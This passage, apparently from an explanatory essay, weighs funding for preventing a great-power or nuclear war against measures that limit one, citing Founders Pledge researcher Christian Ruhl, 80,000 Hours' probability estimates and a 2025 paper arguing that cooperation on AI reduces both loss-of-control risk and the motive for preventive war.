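If interceptors around Taiwan's ports raised an invader's losses by more than they reduced the defender's, then in the bargaining model they would widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

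### Whether to put prevention first

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, accepts that preparing to limit a nuclear war could make it seem winnable. He still favours more work on the period after the first nuclear weapon explodes, because accidents and unintended escalation happen even when leaders fear nuclear war. Civil defence might also deter an attack by making its results harder to predict. Nobody knows whether limiting a nuclear war is harder than preventing one, so he would fund both and avoid relying on methods that could all fail together.

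This is a strong argument for measures that barely change leaders' incentives, such as a hotline that can survive an attack. It is a weaker argument for a missile shield, which could make a deliberate war more likely while protecting against an accidental one. 80,000 Hours also thinks the next great-power war is more likely to start by a leader's choice than by accident.

The case for prevention rests partly on how likely a great-power war is and how bad it could be. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of one before 2050 at about one in three. It puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. Preventing a war avoids all of its harm, whereas shelters and spare transformers would help least in the very largest wars.

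Better relations would also help in peacetime. Hostile states find it harder to cooperate against pandemics, and they may neglect safety to develop AI faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that cooperation on AI would reduce both the danger of losing control of AI and the motive for preventive war. Preparing to limit a war does little to reduce either. But 80,000 Hours admits that reducing the risk of great-power war seems very difficult, and thousands of people already work on it.

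Timing also favours funding prevention now, because governments would spend heavily on limiting the damage once a war had begun, when it would be too late to prevent it. The exception is protection that takes years to prepare, such as spare transformers and plans for stopping a war.
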